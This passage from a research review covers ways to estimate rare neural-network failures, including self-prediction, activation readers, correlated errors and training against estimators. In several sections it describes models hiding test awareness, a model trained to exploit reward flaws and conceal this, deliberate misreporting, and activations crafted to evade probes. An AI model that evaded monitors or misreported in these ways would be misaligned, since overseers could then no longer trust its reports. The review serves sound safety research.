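The proof uses formulas made of k clauses, each of which is false for one combination of its three variables. Neyman treats the choice of which variables to negate as extra input bits, so that one large circuit contains a whole family of formulas. Over the whole family, the average output is known to be (7/8)ᵏ. Short proofs also show that the output is 0 whenever a particular clause is false. By linearity, the estimates for the inputs that make that clause false must average 0, and since none can be negative, each must be 0. Every other estimate is at most 1, and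 the overall average can reach (7/8)ᵏ only if they all equal 1, so the estimator is right about every input. Linearity then gives the exact number of solutions for any formula in the family. The theorem applies to any fast estimator that accepts proofs, whether a person wrote it or training produced it.

Databases offer a practical comparison of learned estimators with and without built-in rules. Before running a query, a database estimates how many rows will match it, a step called cardinality estimation. Dividing this estimate by the number of rows in the table gives a probability. In *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (2021), Wang, Qu and colleagues checked five learned methods against simple rules, including that narrowing a query should never raise the estimate and that the estimates for two parts of a range should add up to the estimate for the whole.

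Four of the five methods broke both of these rules. In one case, narrowing a query's range raised the estimate by about 60%. The exception was DeepDB, which obeyed every rule in the study because it combines simple histograms using only addition and multiplication. But Naru was the most accurate method overall on unchanging data, even though it broke several of the rules, including the rule that the same query should always get the same answer, which it broke because it relies on random sampling.

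### Coherent estimates under the wrong distribution

The database result has a general explanation. Suppose an estimator calculates every average perfectly, but over an input distribution D′ instead of the true distribution D. Then

E_D′[aX + bY] = aE_D′[X] + bE_D′[Y],

so its estimates are linear. It also gets constants right, never returns a negative number for a square, and makes the parts of every probability add up to the whole. All these facts hold for averages over any distribution.

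The estimates can still be wrong by any factor. Suppose a network fails on one in 10,000 of the inputs in some region R and on no others. If R has probability 10⁻⁵ under D, the network's true failure probability is 10⁻⁹. If R has probability 10⁻¹¹ under D′, the estimator returns 10⁻¹⁵. If the failure is split into two parts, the estimator might return 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, which add up to exactly 10⁻¹⁵. The coherence loss is then zero, so training on it would leave the millionfold error unchanged.

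Adding more rules of this kind would not help. When the number of possible inputs is finite, any estimates that are linear, correct on constants and never negative for a non-negative quantity are averages over some distribution. The rules can therefore exclude estimates that fit no distribution, but they can't identify D among the distributions that remain. Sampling has the same limit, because its estimates are averages over the batch drawn. After a million runs without a failure, it gives mutually consistent estimates of zero for the failure and for every part of it.

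Coherence becomes useful when some of the quantities can be checked. In this example, a tester who knows about R can draw ten million inputs from D, without running the network, and find about 100 in R. That exposes the estimator's figure of 10⁻¹¹ as wrong. If the tester can also generate inputs inside R, a million runs of the network on them will produce about 100 failures. The rule

P(R and failure) = P(R) × P(failure given R)

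then gives 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁹, with a relative error of about 14%. Brute force would have needed some 5 × 10¹⁰ runs for the same precision.

Here a coherence rule combines two measurable numbers into a label for an event too rare to measure. Splitting uses the same decomposition, and both methods can miss a trigger that nobody has thought of. None of the checked quantities would involve the trigger, so an estimator could match all of them and still miss the failure.

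### Consistency checks on forecasters

Language models that forecast world events face a similar shortage of labels, because the outcomes lie in the future. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested such models on ten rules. They treated a model's probabilities as betting odds and measured the profit that a gambler could guarantee by exploiting contradictions. If the model gives probability p to an event and q to its negation, this profit is

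−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is zero when p + q = 1. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 it is about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for a violation. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 also give 0.01, but 0.01 and 0.89, which fall short of 1 by the same amount, give 0.057.

The forecasting questions came from prediction markets and from news articles about events after the models' training data ended, so the true outcomes were available for comparison. The table gives the violation rates of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, and the correlation across models between violations and forecasting error. Each cell gives the figure for market questions first, then the figure for news questions.

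| Rule | Violations by o1-mini | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrases have equal probability | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| All ten rules together | not reported | 0.62, 0.49 |

More coherent models were usually more accurate, most clearly when coherence was measured with the rule for conditional probabilities. The comparison covered few models, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both.

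Enforcing coherence was less successful. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks a model several related questions, finds the consistent set of probabilities that would earn a gambler the most by betting against the model's original answers, and returns the corrected figure. This made forecasts more coherent on the rules it enforced, but it did not reliably improve accuracy or coherence on other rules. A model that answers 50% to everything would pass seven of the ten checks, including the one on negation. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on such a measure could learn to satisfy it without forecasting any better. They suggest training against an adversary that looks for checks the model will fail, although even a model that passed every check could still make inaccurate forecasts.

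### Searching for truth by consistency

Burns, Ye and colleagues used a coherence loss as the whole training signal in 2022. Their method, contrast-consistent search, tries to find out from a language model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. It turns each question into a pair of statements, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". A small probe reads the activations for each and returns a probability p that the statement is true. The training loss is

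(p(x⁺) + p(x⁻) − 1)² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second prevents the probe from answering 50% every time. Trained without labels, the probe was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the model's own direct answers.

However, swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the loss unchanged, so someone still has to determine which of the probe's answers means "true". In 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that probes for features unrelated to truth can also minimise the loss. For any yes-or-no feature h of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe with p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h has a loss of exactly zero. In one experiment, they added the word "banana" or "shed" at random to the end of each pair of statements. The probe often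 learned to detect which word was there instead of the answer to the question.

The original success must therefore have come from something other than the consistency rule, most likely from truth being a prominent feature of the activations in those datasets. Wen, Ankner and colleagues found a similar dependence in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Their method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a language model can predict from one another. On tasks such as judging solutions to maths problems, training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct ones. But when the labels were supposed to match an arbitrary preference, for poems that mention the sun, they were no better than chance.

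Coherence constraints can bring out a concept that a pretrained model already represents strongly. There is little reason to expect a model to represent another network's failure probability that strongly, especially when the failure is too rare to have appeared in any data. An estimator trained on coherence alone might instead learn some easier property of the weights that satisfies the same constraints.

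### Logical induction

An explicit algorithm can also learn to be coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "the trillionth digit of π is 7". The algorithm works in steps called days. Each day it receives new proofs and revises its probabilities for all statements.

The probabilities act as prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The traders are all the programs that can choose their trades efficiently. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the prices of a statement and its negation always added up to 1.1, a trader could sell one share in each every day, collect 1.10, and owe 1.00 whichever was true. Preventing such profits forces the prices to form a coherent set of probabilities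 in the limit.

Traders can also profit from forecasts that are coherent but wrong. Suppose only a tenth of the statements in an easily recognised sequence turn out to be true, while the algorithm keeps pricing them at 0.5. A trader who sells them will make money as the proofs come in, until the price falls. The proofs correct the market's prices, much as checkable quantities would correct an estimator of network behaviour.

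Logical induction is explicit but not deductive. Christiano and colleagues describe the algorithm as giving more weight to programs that have predicted well so far. It would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture on the basis of the standard heuristic argument alone, though Christiano and colleagues noted in 2022 that it would eventually learn to rely on such arguments after they had succeeded.

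The guarantees also hold only in the limit, with no useful bound on how long a particular probability can stay wrong. The algorithm is far too slow to run on problems of realistic size. Exhaustive calculation would eventually settle a given network's failure probability, but long before then the algorithm's estimate would depend on programs that had done well on other, easier quantities.

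## Can a network estimate its own behaviour?

An outside predictor has to learn how weights produce behaviour by training on thousands of other networks, and a new frontier model doesn't have thousands of comparable networks to train on. A copy of the model has an advantage because it already contains the weights that make the model fail on some inputs. If a little fine-tuning could get the copy to report what those weights do, it might need far fewer labels than a predictor that has to learn to interpret them from scratch.

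Usually after some fine-tuning, developers can ask a language model what it would do in a given situation. They can also train a copy of the model to take the original's activations as input and describe them in words, but someone must then turn the description into an estimate of behaviour. A closely related model, such as an earlier version, could do either job instead.

### Self-prediction

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked language models hypothetical questions about their own output. A model might be given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the continuation it would have written. Other questions were whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The questions were about properties of the output because a model can produce the output itself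 just by answering the prompt. The models could not write out any reasoning first.

Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always guesses the most common answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% on datasets it had not trained on.

Binder and colleagues then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama with only 31.8%. GPT-4o reached 49.4% on itself, and Llama reached 36.6% on GPT-4o. If the examples contained everything there is to learn, the two models should have predicted equally well. More examples would probably not have closed the gap, because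 in a separate test GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

Self-predictions also partly tracked changes to the model. After training GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from another model, with no hypothetical questions in the data. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A separate predictor trained on GPT-4o's old behaviour would have had no information about the change.

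Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Early layers might work out that the continuation is "Fuji", and later layers might extract the "u". They did not test this mechanism, but it would explain why the models could not beat the guessing rule when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a response. A model can't compose a whole review internally before it writes the first word.

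This limits how useful self-prediction is for estimating network quantities. When the answer is short, asking the model to predict it takes about as much computation as running the model, and Binder and colleagues concede that one could simply run it. Self-prediction would save computation on long outputs, but it failed on those.

Asking a model to predict its own behaviour might be more useful for situations that testers can't stage. With the model that misbehaves once it infers that the year is 2032, a tester could describe that condition to the model instead of forging a convincing document. However, the experiments gave models complete prompts, so they provide no evidence that a model can predict its behaviour from a description of a whole class of inputs.

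Self-predictions would also need to be far more accurate to estimate how often rare events occur. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million, and it wrongly predicts failure on 1% of the harmless inputs. Averaging its predictions gives a failure rate of about 1%, which is 10,000 times too high.

### Is there privileged access?

The privileged access hypothesis is that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer can't get. Binder and colleagues found that models had an advantage in predicting simple properties of their own short answers. They found no advantage in predicting whether a model would change its answer after a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", which is closer to what a safety estimator would need to predict. Llama predicted its own reactions with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

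Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested for privileged access to a model's internals. In one task, they replaced an activation in a target model with the corresponding activation from a different input, such as a sentence about Rome instead of Paris. A second model, the explainer, had to predict whether the target's output would change, and to what. In another task, the target answered a multiple-choice question that included a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer had to predict the effect of removing the hint. They got the labels by carrying out these interventions.

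The model being predicted was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A trained copy of it exactly predicted the effect of swapping activations 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B after the same training. For the effect of hints, the figures were 83.4% and 58.1%. Untrained Qwen scored below 10% on both tasks, so any access the model has to its own internals helps little without training.

Part of the gap on hints may exist because a copy of Qwen can answer the question without the hint and report the result, while Llama has to guess which answer Qwen would give. But Qwen was also better at the narrower task of predicting whether the answer would change, scoring 87.0 out of 100 compared with Llama's 70.5.

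In a third task, the explainer received a direction in the activation space of the target, here Llama-3.1-8B, and had to describe the inputs that activate it. The first column of scores measures how well the descriptions matched existing ones for directions held out of training. The second measures how well descriptions of complete activation vectors, which were not in the training data, predicted where in a text the vector would be active. Both scores have a maximum of 100.

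| Explainer | Held-out directions | Complete activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the target itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, the previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, with a pretrained translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No training, target itself, best of five attempts | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target's close relatives did about as well as the target, so the advantage doesn't depend on a model examining itself. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to similar activations. The 70B model's result supports this, since it scored only 12.6 on complete activations when its translation layer started from random values. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes the same point as a criticism, arguing that better explanations are no evidence of introspection in the psychological sense, because a model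 is already built to process its own kind of activations and any other model must first learn to translate them.

Someone building an estimator may care more about needing fewer labels than about what the effect is called. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores on its own activations, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores, which were lower than Llama's.

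Another weakness of comparing two models, as *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out, is that differences in training data or built-in tendencies may affect how well they predict each other, for reasons unrelated to introspection. Binder and colleagues tested each pair in both directions, which rules out one model simply being the better predictor. Each model may still find behaviour like its own easier to learn.

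*Would this change your answer?* (August 2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge claims about how a model's behaviour would change under altered conditions. Each model learned from claims about itself and, separately, from claims about the other. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Training substantially improved self-prediction, even on prompts from a different source, but another model could apparently learn the same things from the same examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites a similar result for sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Models estimated their own temperature no better than that of other models.

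So far, the advantage is clearest for reproducing a short computation or interpreting a vector. The evidence is much weaker for predicting a general tendency, such as giving in to pressure.

### Models that read activations

*LatentQA* introduced a way to train a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Training requires activations paired with questions and answers, which researchers can create by putting a known fact into the other model's prompt. For example, if the prompt tells that model to talk about quantum mechanics, researchers already know the correct answer to a question about its topic.

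In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested such models on tasks far from their training data. In one test, they fine-tuned a model to give clues to a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle identified both the word and the game from the model's activations. Adding more varied training tasks consistently improved the results.

It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from information that only the activations contain. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text. Someone who already has the text would then learn nothing new. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, other researchers showed that models could solve standard benchmarks for these methods without access to the target's internals.

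Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found a way to train without question-and-answer labels. They started with two copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h and writes a text z of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which keeps only the early layers, receives the text and tries to recover the vector. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

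‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers first taught both copies on summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the verbalizer wrote nonsense. After this first stage, the reconstructions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and full training raised this to between 60% and 80%.

Computing the reconstruction error doesn't require knowing what an activation means, which avoids the shortage of labels. But a low error does not show that the text is true. The explanations contained false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighbouring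 tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to check whether Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, represented test scenarios as tests without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as test-aware if the explanation for any of them mentioned an evaluation. Two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts counted as test-aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were test-aware by this measure, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested in its output. This also matters for sampling, because a failure rate measured in tests is misleading if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

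However, the percentages are not calibrated, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them only to compare conditions. In a blackmail scenario, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed in its written output, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage.

Despite these limits, activation readers may become more necessary. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warns that models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Anthropic's interpretability team, for which Lindsey wrote the update, thinks translating internal activity into text is tractable and has built production monitors that use it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

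### Shared blind spots

A copy may also make the same mistakes as the original. Suppose a model gives dangerous medical advice because its training data contained a false claim about a drug. A copy that predicts whether the model's advice will be harmful was trained on the same claim, so it will predict that the advice is safe.

An estimator that shares a model's blind spots can miss many more failures than tests on other models suggest. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of inputs, and tests on other models suggest that an estimator misses 10% of bad cases. If the estimator's misses are unrelated to the reasons this model fails, 0.1% of all inputs lead to undetected misbehaviour, or 1,000 in a million uses. If the estimator shares the model's blind spots and misses 80% of this model's bad cases, the rate rises to 0.8%, or 8,000 in a million uses.

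Shared blind spots also make the estimated failure rate too low. With independent misses and no false alarms, the estimator flags 0.9% of inputs, and dividing by the 90% detection rate gives the correct 1%. With shared blind spots, it flags only 0.2%, and the same correction gives 0.22%, about 4.5 times too low.

Adding a second estimator helps less if its misses overlap with those of the first. If each misses a fraction m of bad cases and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the fraction that both miss is

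m² + ρm(1 − m).

For m = 0.1, this is 1% if the misses are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if the two always miss the same cases.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. If a question has four options, two models choosing randomly among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. On one leaderboard, models agreed 60% of the time. Errors were substantially more correlated between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between models that were individually more accurate.

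*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a measure that also accounts for correct answers and the probabilities that models assign to each option. It likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. It also found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. The cause doesn't affect the arithmetic above, since a case that every estimator misses goes undetected whatever the reason. But these figures are for exam-style questions, so we can't use them to determine whether the miss rate for a particular safety failure is 10% or 80%.

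Using an estimator with different training data, a different architecture or a different developer should reduce the overlap. But it also loses some of the advantage of using a copy, because Qwen was much worse than Llama's relatives at describing Llama's activations. If the most capable models make similar mistakes regardless of who built them, changing developer will solve only part of the problem.

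Checks on known cases can measure how often an estimator misses a model's failures. If people review 10,000 random outputs from a model that misbehaves 1% of the time, they should find about 100 bad cases. If the estimator misses 80 of them, its miss rate for this model is clearly well above 10%. The reviewers must be able to recognise misbehaviour, and they must find the cases without the estimator's help, because otherwise the sample will leave out the cases it misses. Such a review is not feasible for a failure that occurs once in a billion uses. Researchers can test the estimator on planted failures instead, but it may catch those and still miss natural ones.

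### Deliberate misreporting

An estimator that shares the network's blind spot reports its best guess, but the guess is wrong. A model could also represent the right answer internally and report something else. Training might produce this if it rewarded reassuring answers, or if the model had acquired a goal that an honest report would obstruct. The errors would then be concentrated in the cases that matter most.

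Checks on known cases are less useful when a network estimates its own behaviour, because a model that can tell a check from a real question could answer every check correctly and still misreport elsewhere. A measured miss rate of 10% would not rule out a true rate of 80%. This is a practical concern because there is evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 represented some evaluations as tests without mentioning it, although that is not evidence of misreporting. The checks would therefore have to look like ordinary use to the model.

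A model from another developer does not automatically share the first model's goals when it is built to estimate the first model's behaviour. Using one therefore addresses misreporting more directly than it addresses mistakes that both models make. This remedy fails if both models have learned to give reassuring answers for the same reason, such as similar rewards in training.

Activation readers offer another remedy, because training rewards the verbalizer for conveying what is in an activation rather than for giving an acceptable answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may therefore report honestly even when the target model would not. They tested something close to this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. The verbalizer started as a copy of this model and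 trained only on generic text, but its explanations still revealed the hidden motive. Some even named the fictitious Oxford study from which the model had learned about the flaws. An automated auditor given these explanations could identify the motive without access to the model's training data.

This is encouraging, but researchers had planted the concealment, and the result depended on the layer. A verbalizer for a later layer mentioned individual flaws but not the motive behind them. The reconstruction objective also allows omissions. If the reconstructions miss 20% to 40% of the variance, the verbalizer can leave out a fact that makes up a tiny part of an activation and incur almost no penalty. Li and colleagues advise developers to always check self-descriptions against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

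An earlier version of the model might be a compromise. If it predates the training that caused the misbehaviour, it has not learned to conceal it, and the results for Llama's relatives suggest that it could still read the newer model's activations well. However, it would share any blind spots that come from their common training, and it might lack the concepts needed to describe what the newer model has learned since. The verbalizer that named the Oxford study, by contrast, had inherited its knowledge of that study from the model under investigation.

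## What happens when a network is optimised against its estimator?

Training a network to score better on an estimate of its behaviour can make the estimate misleading, even if the network conceals nothing. ARC plans to train networks to lower their estimated probability of catastrophe. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) likewise describes using explanations of a network to define a better loss function.

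Gradient descent can lower any estimate that is a differentiable function of the weights. Wu points out that if the estimate comes from importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, which finds inputs that make a model fail and trains on them. A deductive estimate might go further because it doesn't require a failing input. ARC suggests that a red team, whose job is to make the model fail, could choose the mean and covariance of a Gaussian input distribution to maximise the estimated risk. Training would then change the model to lower the estimate.

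Optimising a network against its estimator can lower the estimate either by making the network safer or by increasing the estimator's error. In an online discussion of ARC's proposal, one of its authors raised the problem of knowing whether the estimates are reasonable, "especially when you train against them".

### Choosing the lowest estimate

Even choosing the finished network with the lowest estimated failure rate favours underestimates. Suppose 1,000 candidate networks each fail once in a million uses, and an estimator is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, with the base-10 logarithm of its error normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The lowest of the 1,000 estimates will then typically be about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 1,700 times too low, although that network is no safer than the others.

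If the candidates really differ, choosing the one with the lowest estimate helps, but that estimate still exaggerates the improvement. Suppose the true failure probabilities also vary by a typical factor of ten around one in a million. The chosen network will typically be about 200 times safer than one in the middle of the range, but its estimate will be about 200 times too low.

Rare but large errors are more dangerous. Suppose 999 candidates fail once in a million uses, and the estimator is exactly right about all of them. The last candidate fails once in a hundred uses, but its estimated failure rate is 10⁻⁹. A developer who picks the network with the lowest estimate will always choose this one, even though the estimator is right about 99.9% of the candidates.

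Gradient descent is a stronger form of selection than choosing from a set of candidates because it can find misjudged networks outside that set. Each step changes the weights in the direction that lowers the estimate fastest. An estimator's average accuracy on random or held-out networks is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the networks that gradient descent reaches.

A second estimator can expose the problem if it played no part in the selection and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Sampling can serve as the second estimator for common failures, but not for a failure with probability 10⁻⁹, so the developer would need another way to estimate that probability. If the developer keeps training until both estimators give low estimates, the second is no longer an independent check.

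### Training against a learned estimator

A learned estimator is easy to optimise against because it is differentiable end to end. But it was trained only on past networks, and optimisation can move a network's weights to where the estimator's predictions are wrong.

In the study by Unterthiner and colleagues, the best predictor of a small image classifier's accuracy used 56 statistics of its weights. Randomly shuffling the weights within each layer would leave all 56 unchanged, so the predictor would return the same accuracy as before, even though the shuffled classifier would almost certainly do little better than guessing. Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks, so the collection used to test the predictor contained none, and the predictor's high score didn't reveal this failure. A predictor that reads every weight would probably detect the shuffling, but it too has been tested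 only on the kinds of network in its collection.

Evidence suggests that similar failures occur when one model trains against another. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (FAR.AI, 2024) concludes from earlier theory and experiments that a "student" model will usually exploit the "teacher" model that scores it.

Activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's hidden activations, have a related weakness. They add almost no computation to running the model, as *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) notes, which makes them attractive as monitors. But *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) shows that activations optimised to look harmless to a monitor can still produce harmful behaviour. This attack searches over activations, whereas training against an estimator can change every weight in the network.

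Amortized inference shows that training against a learned approximation can be safe if its errors go only one way. A variational autoencoder is a model of data that trains together with an encoder, a network that approximates the hidden causes z of each data point x. The training score is

log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to the data point, q(z|x) is the encoder's approximation and p(z|x) is the exact answer. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the encoder's error and is never negative. A bad encoder can therefore make the model look worse than it is, but never better. Training may favour models that suit the encoder, but it can't produce a falsely good score. A predictor of failure probabilities has no such guarantee, and its most dangerous errors are the ones that make a network look safer.

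An obvious remedy is to retrain the estimator after each round of optimisation. The developer measures how often the new network fails and adds the result to the estimator's training data. If failures are common enough to measure, this helps correct the errors that the optimisation exploited. The next round may exploit a different error, so the developer has to keep measuring new networks.

When failures are rare, retraining the estimator can reinforce its errors. Suppose optimisation has produced a network that fails once in ten million uses, but its estimated failure rate is 10⁻¹². A test of 100,000 runs has a 99% chance of showing no failures. The network's failure rate would then be labelled as zero, and training on that label would help keep the estimate too low.

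### Correlations that the estimator doesn't track

A hand-designed estimator calculates its estimate from the weights of the network it is given, so a dangerous network can't get a low estimate by resembling safe ones. If someone shuffled the weights, covariance propagation would calculate a new estimate from the new weights. The weakness of hand-designed estimators is the presumption of independence, because training can create correlations that they don't track.

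Suppose a model fails exactly when two internal events, A and B, happen together. Each has probability 1/1000 and they are independent, so an estimator that multiplies the two probabilities correctly returns 10⁻⁶. Further training halves the probability of each event but makes them always happen together. The estimator, which still treats them as independent, returns 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, a quarter of its earlier estimate. The true probability is 5 × 10⁻⁴, 500 times what it was before.

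In this example, the estimate doesn't depend on the correlation between A and B, so training on the estimate neither creates the correlation nor prevents it. The correlation could still arise because it helps the model with its main task. In other cases, training to lower the estimate rewards errors. In the earlier example, sparse covariance propagation estimated the average of a square as −1.2, but this average can't be negative. Training to minimise that estimate would move the weights towards settings that produce such impossible values, because no correct estimate could be as low.

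ARC gives an example in which a layer-by-layer method misses a perfect correlation. The first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, which gives "yes" half the time, and passes on both the answer and the input. The second layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, but a method that doesn't account for how the first answer was computed treats the two as independent and estimates a 50% probability of agreement. If an event required 30 such agreements, each for a different function, the method would estimate its probability at about 10⁻⁹, even though it always happens. ARC concludes that an estimator must model the whole network at once to detect when two layers perform the same computation.

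A developer could avoid false reassurance by calculating a guaranteed upper bound instead of a best guess. Interval propagation, a standard technique for proving that small changes to an input can't alter a network's answer, tracks the range of values that each neuron could take. These ranges can quickly become too wide. If x lies between −1 and 1, then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2 for their sum, which is actually |x| and never exceeds 1. If every layer doubled the range in this way, it would be about a billion times too wide after 30 layers. ARC uses best guesses because it considers guaranteed estimates intractable in general, but a best guess can be too low.

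An accurate estimate can also be too small to use in training. If a trigger has probability 10⁻⁴⁰ under the red team's distribution, the gradient of the failure probability will usually be too small to distinguish from ordinary training noise. In the comments on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher lists the problem of small estimates getting "lost in the noise" as one of the most serious objections. Training on the logarithm of the estimate would strengthen the signal, but it would reward halving a risk of 10⁻⁴⁰ as much as halving a risk of 10⁻⁴.

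### Small networks trained on a deductive estimate

Wu tested what happens when training optimises a deductive estimate directly. The task was the second-largest-number problem from ARC's AlgZoo, with 4 to 8 numbers as input. The recurrent networks had 3 to 6 hidden neurons and fewer than 100 parameters each, too few to do the task perfectly.

Accuracy is hard to optimise by sampling. A tiny change in the weights almost never changes whether the network answers a particular input correctly, so the gradient on any finite sample is zero. Developers therefore usually train on cross-entropy, a smooth loss that rewards a high probability for the correct answer. Cross-entropy also rewards extra confidence in answers that are already correct, which can use up capacity that a small network needs elsewhere. But accuracy over the whole input distribution does change smoothly with the weights, so an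 estimate of it can have a useful gradient.

Wu's estimator, Gaussian Mixture Half-space Pruning (GMHP), divides the possible inputs into regions. It starts with one region for each choice of which input numbers are largest and second-largest, and approximates the inputs in each region by a Gaussian. At every ReLU, it splits each region into parts where the neuron is active and inactive, then updates the probability, mean and covariance of both parts. The network is linear within each region, which makes its output easy to calculate. The number of regions would double at each ReLU, so GMHP keeps only the 10,000 most probable. At the end, it estimates how often the correct output is the highest in each remaining region and combines the results.

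For each of 16 network sizes, Wu trained five networks on cross-entropy until they stopped improving and kept the most accurate one. Wu then continued training it on GMHP and, separately, on two losses that use sampled inputs. Sigmoid separation is a smoothed version of accuracy that concentrates on answers close to changing from wrong to right or back. Hook loss penalises answers that are wrong or correct by too small a margin. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

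| Further training on | Sizes that improved | Average change | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMHP | 11 of 16 | +0.5 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Sigmoid separation | 14 of 16 | +1.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Hook loss | 4 of 16 | −2.0 | 1.9 | 6.7 |

Wu considers this the first compelling example of a deductive estimator outperforming a traditional machine learning method. GMHP usually improved on cross-entropy, the standard choice. But sigmoid separation, which also targets accuracy but uses ordinary sampling, did better than GMHP at 13 of the 16 sizes. Much of the gain over cross-entropy may therefore come from a better objective rather than from deduction.

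When a network had only three inputs, Wu could calculate its accuracy exactly and train on that value. For a network with three hidden neurons, this raised accuracy from 83.8% to 85.4%, a gain of 1.6 points, compared with 0.9 points from sigmoid separation. But training was unstable, and accuracy later fell to 83.1% before slowly recovering. Optimisation can therefore produce some bad results even when the estimate has no error.

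The experiment also shows that an inaccurate estimate can be a good training target. For the network with four inputs and three hidden neurons, GMHP underestimated the accuracy by many percentage points, but the estimate and the true accuracy rose together. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the estimate, so a constant error does no harm. But a safety limit depends on the estimate's actual value, so an estimate that is too low by a constant factor could let a dangerous network pass.

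Wu also found a small case in which optimisation exploited an estimator's error. When GMHP kept fewer regions, it predicted accuracy less well during training. Wu attributes this to training improving the network's answers in the largest regions at the expense of the smaller ones, which the estimator had discarded. If the failures that matter are rare, they are likely to be in such small regions.

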